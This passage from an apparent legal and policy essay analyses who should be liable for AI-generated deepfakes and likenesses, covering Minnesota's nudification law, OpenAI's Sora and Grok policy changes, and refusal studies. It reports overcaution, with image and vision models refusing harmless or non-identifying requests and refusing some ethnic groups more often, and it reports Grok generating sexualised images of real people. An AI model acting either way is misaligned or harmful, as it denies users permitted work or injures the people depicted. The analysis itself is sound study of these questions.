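They would rely on the same design defect claim as the Grok plaintiffs, and they suggest two safeguards. The first is traceability, for instance through registered accounts and a hidden watermark that links each file to its creator. The second is to stop the software from making sexual images of identifiable people, which a company could do by accepting only text requests for sexual images. A company that took reasonable precautions would not be liable even if a user still managed to make a deepfake.

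It remains uncertain whether software is a product under American law, though the European Union now treats it as one. American courts may also reject product liability claims for purely emotional harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues respond that this limit exists to prevent endless claims, which is not a danger when each plaintiff appears in the image.

They also suggest that victims could claim a company's profits instead of their own losses. Those profits could be measured as the money the company saved by leaving out safeguards, or as everything it earned from the unsafe product. If safeguards would have cost $2 million and the product earned $50 million, the second measure would be 25 times the first. The second measure seems excessive for a general image model, since most of the $50 million would have come from customers who harmed nobody.

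The proposed safeguards would protect some people better than others. A ban on uploads would help the neighbour, whose face the model has never learned, but it would do little for the singer unless the developer or operator also blocked names.

Traceability would partly restore the case for user liability by making users easier to sue, but it would burden anonymous speakers. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would require it only for depictions of real people, but that would still include political satire. A watermark that anyone could decode might reveal a satirist's identity to the politician depicted. It would be safer for company B to keep the identifying record and disclose it only under a court order. Users can also remove watermarks, although teenagers acting on impulse often won't try.

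The article treats companies A and B alike, which is its main weakness as a guide to choosing between them. It compares an AI company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable when a child fires it. That comparison suits an app that exists to undress people in images, but it suits company A much less well because A sells a model with many ordinary uses to another business, which can add its own checks. B should bear the loss if it switched off a working filter that A supplied, but A should share the loss if it concealed a serious flaw in the filter.

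### Video recorders and file sharing

Copyright law offers two well-known rules for general tools. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because viewers were using it to copy television programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use.

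In *Grokster*, the file-sharing case discussed earlier, the Supreme Court added liability for companies that promote unlawful copying. It relied on evidence that the defendants had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more from advertising as use of their software grew. It said the lack of a filter would not be enough by itself. In *Cox v. Sony Music* (2026), the Court held that an internet provider was not liable merely because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright.

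Applied to likenesses, these rules would differ from both the manufacturer proposal and the primary-purpose test in Tennessee's law:

| Rule | What a court asks | Company A's general video model | An app with 50 unlicensed celebrity voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer responsibility, extended to all likenesses | Did the company leave out affordable safeguards? | Liable if it did | Probably liable |
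| Primary-purpose test | Is the tool mainly for making unauthorised replicas? | Not liable | Probably liable |
| *Sony* | Does the tool have substantial lawful uses? | Not liable | Uncertain, because customers could use the voices for parody |
| *Grokster* | Did the company promote unlawful use? | Liable only if it did | Liable if its marketing encouraged unlawful use |

Under *Sony* and the primary-purpose test, liability depends on the tool as a whole. If 99% of the videos from A's model are lawful, A would not be liable under either, even if a cheap check would have stopped most of the other 1%. The manufacturer proposal has the advantage of making liability depend on whether A should have used that check. Its disadvantage is that A may not learn which checks a jury considers reasonable until after it has released the model.

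Minnesota's brief quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Grokster* that suing the distributor may be "the only practical alternative" when there are too many direct infringers to sue. This supports the practical case against relying on user liability, but it does not support liability without fault, because the Court still required proof of intent.

### After a developer releases the weights

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer add a filter or close an abusive customer's account.

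Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues offer three responses to the concern that others could remove the safeguards from code a developer releases. The law could hold whoever removed the safeguards liable. It could also treat the developer as careful enough if its licence forbade removing them. They add that removing safeguards takes some expertise, which would discourage casual users.

None of these would help the singer much. The person who removed the safeguards may be as anonymous as the person who made the advert, and a licence relies on such people keeping their word. Removing safeguards takes expertise, but that protects victims only until one expert shares the modified model. Image models tuned to depict particular people have been downloaded nearly 15 million times, as mentioned earlier, which suggests how widely a small number of skilled users can spread their work.

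An open-weight developer should therefore be liable for what it does before release. It can leave sexual images out of the training data or decline to publish an add-on that clones a particular singer. It has fewer options with a general speech model that can copy any voice from a sample, since there is no recording of the singer to remove. If the law made that developer pay for every misuse, its safest choice would be not to release the model. People who use voice cloning because illness has damaged their speech would then lose access to it too.

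It makes more sense to pursue anyone who distributes a version of the model tuned to the singer's voice, and any site that continues to host it after a valid complaint. But the singer may have no identifiable person to pursue if the user keeps the tuned model private and posts the advert anonymously.

### Minnesota's law on nudification

The Minnesota law that xAI is challenging puts liability directly on the provider. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force from 1 August 2026, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture or video, and from nudifying one for the user. The law also bans advertising for such services.

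Software nudifies a picture of an identifiable person if it alters the picture to show an intimate part that the original did not, and the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The person depicted can sue the provider for up to three times their losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The state's attorney general can separately seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. According to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the state's House of Representatives, these penalties go into an account for crime victims.

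Penalties can add up quickly. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports xAI's calculation that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion, which is the legal maximum rather than a likely penalty.

The law does not require the provider to know about the image, and it has no exception for consent. It exempts services that require the user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgement in controlling the output. Editing a photograph by hand in Photoshop should therefore fall outside the law. An open-weight developer might also claim the exemption because its model is difficult to install, but the skill must be in controlling the output.

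By contrast, Minnesota's election deepfake law applies to people who spread a deepfake and know, or reasonably should know, that it is one (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). The state has made users liable for political material and providers liable for sexual material.

### xAI's challenge

Minnesota legislators approved the nudification law by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law restricts too much protected speech and punishes providers that prohibit nudified images and enforce their rules. xAI's examples of lawful images at risk include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and the politicians J.B. Pritzker and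 Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law, war rages on*.

Some critics with no sympathy for xAI agree that the law is too broad. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law is not limited to images made without consent, so it might cover people who edit photographs of themselves. The article adds that Minnesota's Supreme Court had already explained, in a case about real intimate images, how to write a law that would survive strict scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposes the final one. Klasfeld reports that FIRE also had objections and that the U.S. Justice Department backed xAI.

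In its brief, the state replies that the law doesn't cover obviously unrealistic satire, that a satirist who wants realism can use Photoshop, and that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one. The first reply is sound but limited. The other two show that people have alternatives, but not what harm the state prevents by banning an edit that the person depicted has agreed to. The state's better argument is that a provider usually can't tell whether a user's claim of consent is true.

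Judge Frank gave two main reasons for refusing to suspend the law on 4 September:

- xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing. He thought that a company facing serious and irreparable harm would have acted sooner.
- The balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state, which wanted to prevent damage that xAI did not dispute.

The order also gave a reason for a state to regulate the tool as well as its users. In a passage Klasfeld quotes, Frank described Minnesota's conclusion that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". He cited an estimate that an AI tool on a social media site had produced 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. "Sexualised" is a wider category than the nudity that Minnesota's law covers.

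Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI appealed the same day. It disputed the finding of delay and argued that Grok has "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, put the law on hold during the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) explains that the court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order. Neither ruling settles whether a state can make providers liable in this way.

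### From sexual images to likeness in general

A rule designed for sexual images only partly fits the singer's advert. Few people have a good reason to make a realistic nude image of a real person without consent, so banning this capability in software prevents little lawful expression. But many people, including satirists, teachers, biographers and anyone restoring a family photograph, have good reasons to depict a real person clothed.

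Sexual images are also easier to recognise. Software can often detect nudity from the picture alone, but it cannot tell from a video of the singer holding a drink whether the singer agreed or whether the user is selling anything. Minnesota argues that nudification injures someone as soon as the image exists, whereas the singer normally loses a fee only when somebody uses the advert.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues doubt that courts would find a duty to prevent political deepfakes, because these mainly harm the public and raise difficult free speech questions. They hope that safeguards against sexual images will also reduce political deception, for instance by making files traceable.

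A legislature could apply some parts of the approach to non-sexual replicas too, by requiring operators to keep records of who generated them, investigate credible complaints and stop advertising unauthorised imitations. Strict liability for every non-sexual image is much harder to justify.

### The four cases under each allocation

The table shows what would happen if the law held only one party liable in the drink advert and its three variants.

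| Case | Only the user | Only the app operator | Only the model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink advert | The person who chose the endorsement pays, if the singer can find them and they have money | Company B can probably pay and could have checked the name, but it may confuse adverts with sketches | Company A supplied the face but never saw the request, so its main remedy is to remove famous people from the model |
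| Political satire | The satirist answers for their own video, and other users lose nothing | B has a reason to block the politician's name | A has a reason to stop every app that uses its model from depicting politicians |
| Private person | The neighbour may know the user, but a small award may not justify a lawsuit | B received the photograph and could have asked about consent | A never had the neighbour's photograph and could do little except restrict uploads altogether |
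| Open-weight voice | The singer may have nobody to sue | No operator exists | The developer may be able to pay but could prevent the harm only by not releasing the model |

Operator liability gives the best result for the neighbour and a reasonable one for the singer, but user liability is clearly better for satire. Developer liability does not give the best result in any of the four cases, though it would give better results if company A had advertised its model as a way to get free celebrity endorsements or had built a product around one singer's voice.

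### Liability that follows knowledge, control or marketing

Different criteria favour holding different parties liable. Knowledge favours suing the user, and also the operator once it has received a credible complaint. Prevention favours holding the operator liable when someone types a name or uploads a photograph, but imposing a duty on the developer when the danger comes from a specialised model. Profit is a reason to hold companies that sell replicas liable, but not a developer that gives its model away. Ability to pay usually favours suing a company. Protecting lawful expression favours holding the user liable, unless the material has almost no lawful use.

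A mixed rule can hold users liable for the purposes they choose, and also hold app operators or model developers liable when their own conduct justifies it.

Liability should depend first on what the company knew. If the singer sends company B proof that a customer is making fake endorsements, B should have to investigate and, if the complaint is correct, stop serving that customer. Before the complaint, B had no particular reason to suspect the customer. This rule goes further than *Cox*, but B produces the videos itself rather than just providing an internet connection. The rule should treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, because otherwise companies would benefit from not looking. It also needs a penalty for false complaints, or the politician could use it against the satirist.

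An app operator that chooses the 50 celebrities for its voice menu can easily find out whether it has licences, and should be strictly liable if it doesn't, even before anyone complains. For requests that users write themselves, the operator should be liable only if it omitted a check that would have prevented the harm without placing an unreasonable burden on the operator or lawful users. This standard would usually justify a check for nudity, but rarely a ban on politicians' names.

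Marketing is the easiest ground for liability to prove. Minnesota's brief quotes a slogan for undressing apps, "Undress Any Girl You Want", which leaves little doubt about what the seller expects customers to do. Liability based on marketing restricts almost no lawful expression, because a company can avoid it by not promoting unlawful uses. For the same reason, it will miss companies that know their customers want such uses but are careful not to mention them.

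Combining these grounds could expose a company to several claims over one image. Lim (2026), in *The Surprising Virtues of Heterogeneity*, defends the American practice of applying several areas of law to the same conduct, but accepts that the overlap can make developers pay twice. A legislature could prevent this by letting the singer recover each loss only once.

It would also have to decide who bears the loss when the user cannot pay. Suppose the singer loses $200,000, and a court finds the user 70% responsible and company B 30%. If the user has only $3,000 and each pays only their own share, the singer collects $63,000. If B must cover whatever the user cannot pay, the singer collects the full $200,000, but B pays $197,000 even though the user was mostly responsible. That result is fair if B promoted fake endorsements or ignored proof that this customer was making them. If B's only fault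 was a filter that should have been slightly better, it should pay only its $60,000 share.

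## How liability changes what AI systems refuse to make

If the singer wins $200,000 from company B, B will probably tighten its filter. Its later customers, including satirists and people who share the singer's name, may then be unable to make some lawful material. How much they lose depends on what the filter can detect and on what each mistake costs B.

### Five places to stop a likeness

Developers can block a likeness as early as training, by removing a person's pictures from the training data or training the model to decline certain requests. If a model has never learned a singer's face, it generates a stranger's face when a user types the singer's name. The singer's own record company gets the same result, even with a signed licence, because the developer set the model's limits before the licence was signed.

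An app operator can also check the text of each request. A filter that uses only a list of names blocks requests for pictures of a famous singer, but it also blocks a baker with the same name who wants a picture of herself for her shop. A language model that reads the whole request can use phrases such as "recommending a drink" or "mocking the budget speech", which suggest a purpose, though it can't verify that the user has described that purpose truthfully.

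When a user uploads a photograph or recording, software can convert the face or voice into a list of numbers and compare it with stored examples of people the service protects. A user's neighbour is unlikely to be one of those people, so the software would probably miss them. It can also mistake a stranger for someone protected, and this happens more often as the collection grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If the service protects 10,000 people, each upload involves 10,000 comparisons, so about 1 upload in 100 will match somebody by mistake. A service that receives a million uploads a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

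Checking the finished picture or video can catch a famous face that the prompt didn't name. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes how the company's video app checked prompts, several frames of each video and transcripts of the speech. These checks happen before publication, so they cannot show what the user will do with the video.

Finally, a service can refuse by default and make exceptions for people who opt in. In Sora, people recorded their face and voice, chose who could use them, and could withdraw access at any time. Some products avoid the question of other people's consent by modelling only the customer. Apple's Personal Voice, an example Binker Cosen discusses, builds a synthetic voice from the user's own recordings.

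| Check | Consent | Satire | Namesakes | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cannot reflect a licence signed after release | Lost if the model cannot depict the person | Cannot separate people who share a name | May still appear by chance |
| Text of the request | Only the user's claim | Some evidence, if the user states a purpose | Context may separate them | No evidence |
| Uploaded face or voice | Can show that users are depicting themselves, if they also pass a live test | Little evidence of purpose | Separates people who look or sound different | Confuses close matches |
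| Finished output | No evidence | Shows the joke, but not how the user will publish it | Separates people who look or sound different | Confuses close matches |
| Opt-in record | Direct evidence for the uses it covers | Available only if the subject agrees | Separates them if the service verified who enrolled | Depends on the same matching software |

An opt-in record is the best evidence of consent, but it is almost useless for satire, because few politicians will license their own mockery.

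### The cost of serving a request

A company that considers only money should refuse a type of request when *p* × *C* is greater than *v*. Here *p* is the chance that serving one such request leads to a successful claim, *C* is the cost of that claim, and *v* is what the company earns by serving the request.

If an output earns the provider 10 cents and a successful claim costs it $25,000, refusing saves money on average once the chance of such a claim exceeds 1 in 250,000. That threshold would be 1 in 7,500 at California's minimum award of $750, and 1 in 2 million at the singer's usual fee of $200,000.

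Company B cannot calculate the risk of each request, so it has to make rules for whole groups of requests. Suppose a million requests name a celebrity and ten of them lead to successful claims. B would earn $100,000 from the requests and pay $250,000 in claims, so it should block all million. If each lawful request would have given the user 50 cents' worth of enjoyment beyond the price, users lose about $500,000 in total, twice the value of the claims. B has no reason to count that loss except where it drives customers away.

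B can refuse far fewer requests if it can identify the risky ones. Suppose a check can pick out 10,000 requests that mention a product or an endorsement, and nine of the ten claims come from that group. Refusing those 10,000 costs B $1,000 in revenue and avoids $225,000 in claims. The other 990,000 requests produce $99,000 in revenue and one claim of $25,000, so B should serve them. Compared with refusing every request, the check reduces refusals by 99% and still prevents 90% of the claims.

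The same calculation can make a company too permissive with private people. Suppose a million uploads include 1,000 harmful pictures, each of which causes $5,000 of harm, but only one victim discovers the source and wins a claim. B earns $100,000 and pays $25,000, so it keeps serving these requests even though they cause $5 million of harm.

The simple model leaves out the cost of defending lawsuits that B wins. If one satirical video in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend, B spends an average of 50 cents a video on defense, five times its revenue, even if it wins every case. The model also leaves out customers lost because of refusals. If one refusal in 1,000 loses a customer worth $200 in future profit, serving a request is worth another 20 cents to B. The threshold for a $25,000 claim then rises from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 83,000.

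### How the rule changes the refusals

The model's predictions depend on the liability rule. The table assumes that B's filter is imperfect and that B cares only about legal costs and revenue.

| Rule | Famous people | Private people | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every unauthorised replica | Refuse most names unless the person has agreed | Serve many uploads, because few victims find the source and sue | Refuse it where the filter cannot separate it from unlawful uses |
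| Liability after notice | Serve until someone complains, then block that person | Serve, because few people know to complain | Serve until the politician complains |
| User-only liability | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| Primary-purpose test | A general tool serves, while a celebrity voice app needs licences | A general tool serves, while a specialist tool may have to close | A general tool serves |

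Strict liability protects famous people best because they are the most likely to notice a replica and to prove a large financial loss. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) argue in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* that celebrities whose voices are cloned may get help from courts and platforms, while attackers have an incentive to choose people with weaker protection. Their collection of 1,067 incident reports from people in the United States includes members of the general public as well as voice actors and politicians.

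Under a primary-purpose test, B's liability depends on the tool as a whole, so refusing one more request barely affects it. B therefore has reason to watch its marketing and its overall mix of customers, but little reason to examine a particular advert.

Liability that depends on what a company knows can discourage it from looking for problems. Suppose B paid reviewers to sample its videos and they found 100 apparent fake endorsements. B would have to investigate all of them or risk up to $2.5 million in claims, at $25,000 each. If it never looked, it would deal only with the few that led to complaints.

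Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as NO FAKES would, only partly solves this problem. A plaintiff would have to show that B had reason to suspect something and avoided finding out, and a company that never built a monitoring system may have had no particular suspicion. A legislature could also give companies a short period to act on what their own reviews find before treating them as knowing about it, so that B could look without immediately becoming liable for what it found.

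### OpenAI's rules for images and videos

More law has not always led OpenAI to refuse more requests. In March 2025, eight months after Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect, the company loosened its rules for pictures of public figures. Its new image generator, built into the GPT-4o model, could make photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison described the policy on public figures as "much more permissive than for DALL-E", OpenAI's earlier image model (Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*).

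Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that "broad restrictions always feel safest (and easiest!)" but that companies tend to overlook the everyday value these restrictions destroy. OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to protect, so it let anyone its models could depict join an opt-out list. Jang also acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can be hard to separate. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because competitors such as xAI imposed fewer restrictions. In the model above, a company loses more by refusing when it has competitors, because a disappointed customer can go elsewhere.

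Six months later OpenAI took the opposite approach to video. When it released the Sora 2 model and the Sora app on 30 September 2025, it promised to block public figures unless they opted in, according to its *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). The company has since edited that page, but a joint statement it signed on 20 October confirms that opt-in was the policy from the start. Ordinary people had protection too, because at launch OpenAI restricted uploads of pictures that showed a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*.

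OpenAI had an opt-out rule for pictures and an opt-in rule for videos, although American publicity law makes no general distinction between them. The company said it treated videos differently because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound. A convincing video may well make a claim both more likely and more expensive.

The promise failed during the invite-only release, when users generated videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Cranston alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. One talent agency called unauthorised use "exploitation, not innovation", according to Michigan Public (2025), and Creative Artists Agency issued a similar warning. In the joint statement, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness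 Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and announced stronger safeguards. It also promised to answer complaints "expeditiously", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

For living performers, then, enforcement changed more than the written rule did. The rule for dead people changed more clearly. On 16 October, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice King objected to how users were portraying him (Fortune, 2025). The company maintained that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but it let estates and other authorised representatives ask it to stop such depictions. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review commentary, points out that Sora still allowed depictions of other dead celebrities.

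This arrangement resembles liability after notice. Families that complained could get a block, but any user could still generate likenesses of figures without an active estate. King's estate had an unusually strong legal position because the 1982 Georgia case about him had recognised a publicity right that survives death.

Neither Cranston nor the King estate had to sue to get the October changes. Publicity and business relations seem to have produced them more directly than a court could have, although the possibility of a lawsuit gave the complaints weight. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the agencies, which represent many of the performers whose likenesses it might want to license. The agencies, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI announced their support for NO FAKES at the same time.

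By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed its rule on uploads, allowing users to make videos from photographs of friends and family if they stated that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to videos of people who had opted in, and stricter limits still if anyone looked young. Even so, a neighbour's protection now depended partly on the uploader telling the truth about consent. The incentive model predicts roughly this outcome for people who are unlikely to sue.

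OpenAI closed its Sora app on 26 April 2026. It did so because Sora used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The closure is therefore poor evidence that likeness claims drive products off the market.

### Grok and the regulators

xAI's changes to Grok in January 2026 came under more official pressure. On 9 January, after Grok had produced sexualised pictures of real people on a large scale, xAI limited its image tools on X to paying subscribers. A paywall is not a refusal, but it increases the revenue from each request and makes users easier to trace.

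On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Ashley St. Clair and the class-action plaintiffs sued only after the announcement.

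The order of events suggests that regulators and public anger influenced these limits more than the two lawsuits did, though xAI could have expected to be sued. The geographical block is the clearest sign that law affected what Grok refused, because it depended on where the pictures were illegal. The new limits were also narrow. They applied to sexualised edits, where refusals block little lawful expression, and did not require consent for every picture of a real person.

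App stores can pressure developers without a lawsuit or regulator. CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026), an article by a face-recognition company, reports that Apple has banned apps that generate intimate images without consent and added a guideline against hiding harmful features during app review. For a small developer, losing access to the App Store could cost more than any likely damages award. The article also notes that Grok remains available, so a ban on specialised apps does not necessarily extend to a general product with a similar ability.

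### Policies in late 2026

Major services still have different written rules for real people. OpenAI warned in April 2026 that, without safeguards, the realism of ChatGPT Images 2.0 could allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September, describes safeguards built on the same foundations, with additions for new risks. Google checks both prompts and finished images for celebrities, and Suno says it bars artists' names.

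For voices, OpenAI also uses contracts. It offers customers some protection against legal claims, but that protection excludes its Prompt-to-Voice feature, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. A singer whose voice was copied could still sue OpenAI, so ConductAtlas goes too far in concluding that customers and users bear "full legal liability" for the speech. But because OpenAI will not cover the customer's losses, the customer has a reason to add its own consent check.

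YouTube relies on complaints. In October 2025 it began expanding a likeness detection tool to all creators in its Partner Program, who can review videos that seem to show them and ask for removal (Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*). This partly avoids the disincentive to look, because the creator, rather than YouTube, first judges whether a video is unauthorised. But the neighbour would need to be in the Partner Program to use the tool.

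The law firm Fenwick expects that platforms may build notice-and-takedown procedures like those in NO FAKES as a precaution, even if the bill fails (Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026)). A proposed law can therefore change what users can publish without being enacted.

### Measured refusals

In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues sent fourteen image models 1,809 prompts, 414 about celebrities and the rest about fictional characters and logos. The three open-weight models refused none of them. The eleven commercial models refused between about 1% (Stability AI's) and about 50% (Amazon's Titan Image G2) of all prompts. Titan, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or character.

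American publicity law applied to all the companies that sold these services in the United States, so the law alone cannot explain such a wide range of refusal rates. The researchers reached the Amazon and Stability AI models through the same Amazon service, Bedrock, yet Amazon's own models refused about 43% of prompts on average. Amazon may worry more about models that carry its name, or it may let each developer choose its own filter.

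Fame made less difference than the incentive model suggests. Models refused prompts about better-known people and characters only 1.2 times as often as prompts about lesser-known ones. This is a weak test, because the researchers used a language model to choose the names, so even the lesser-known ones were prominent enough for a language model to list. The figure also combines celebrities with characters and logos.

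A service that rarely refuses celebrity prompts may still not produce recognisable pictures of celebrities. Google's Imagen 3 and 4 refused more than 5% of prompts only for superheroes and villains, even though Google has documented checks for celebrities. Across all the models, celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories, but by far the lowest rate of recognisable pictures. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. Some prompts were also too generic to identify anyone. The study counted a refusal only when the service returned an error, so it would have missed a filter that silently replaced the celebrity with a stranger.

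The study did not measure over-refusal, but one result suggests it occurs. Titan refused 18–39% of prompts that described a celebrity's looks without naming the celebrity, depending on the type of description. On average, the fourteen models produced a recognisable celebrity from only 7–8% of such prompts, and no model exceeded 20%. Many of Titan's refusals may therefore have blocked pictures that would have resembled nobody in particular.

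Unrelated features of a request can also affect a model's caution. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models that answer questions about images 1,319 harmless requests, with and without an attached picture. Gemma-3-12B refused 4.5% of the requests as text alone, 15.5% with a photograph and 15.6% with a blank image, so the content of the photograph did not cause the increase. These were not requests to depict people, but a model that reviews uploads for company B could have the same tendency.

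Refusal rates can also differ between groups. *VISTA* (2026) tested how six models responded to questions about pictures of people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time for people in the Asian group and 49% for those in the Middle Eastern group. Qwen2-VL ranged from 35% for the Black group to 51% for the Asian group, while the other four models rarely refused anyone. The task was to describe people rather than generate images of them, so the same gaps may not exist in image generators. But a company that adds a refusal rule should test whether it blocks some groups of customers more often.

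### Permission and provenance

A company could ask an AI model to review consent records before it generates a likeness. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested this in a pilot with 1,014 runs on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. Ren used only her own likeness, with her signed consent, in an original photograph, an edited version and an AI-generated portrait. The proposed use was either a conference programme or a paid skincare advert, and the requester was always a fictional company.

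In the first experiment, Ren varied the licence record, which stated that the subject had agreed, refused, withdrawn consent or agreed only to the other use, or that no licence existed. In a sixth version, the requester claimed to have verbal permission. Most runs included an explicit rule that any use required valid authorisation for that purpose. With this rule, the models approved none of the 540 unauthorised requests, and in the main set of tests they approved all 60 authorised ones.

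Ren also asked the models to write an image-generation brief and a caption for the advert without giving them the rule. The models complied in 12 of 75 unauthorised cases. Nine of these were from ChatGPT, which warned about the licence each time. No model complied when the subject had refused or withdrawn consent. A warning beside a finished advertising brief does little for the person depicted, so company B would need to state the rule itself rather than rely on the model's usual behaviour.

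The second experiment tested whether the models confused permission with provenance, which is information about where a file came from and how it was made. When no licence existed, the models approved 0 of 29 requests if Ren supplied no provenance record, 5 of 30 if Ren supplied one, and 8 of 30 if the record also named the requester as the file's copyright holder.

All 13 wrong approvals involved the AI-generated portrait. The models approved these requests on the grounds that an AI-generated image did not depict a real person, so nobody needed to consent. They made no wrong approvals with the photograph or when the record showed that the subject had refused. Across both experiments, they wrongly blocked only 2 of 174 authorised requests.

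| Information supplied when no licence existed | Photograph approved | AI-generated portrait approved |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Provenance record naming the requester as copyright holder | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The pilot shows that this mistake can happen but does not measure how common it is. It used one person's face and repeated each test three times. The models made decisions or wrote text but did not generate images, and the records were fictional text rather than credentials that software could verify. Ren also discloses involvement in a commercial project on authorised AI likenesses. Even if all 540 unauthorised runs had been independent, finding no errors would not rule out a true error rate of about 1 in 180, so a service with millions of users would need a much larger test.

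The finding still matters for laws that require AI labels. Viewers can learn from a label that the singer never recorded the drink advert, but not whether the singer agreed to it. Ren recommends that a likeness policy explicitly cover AI-generated and edited depictions of identifiable people, and that a reviewer establish whose likeness is involved before considering the file's origin.
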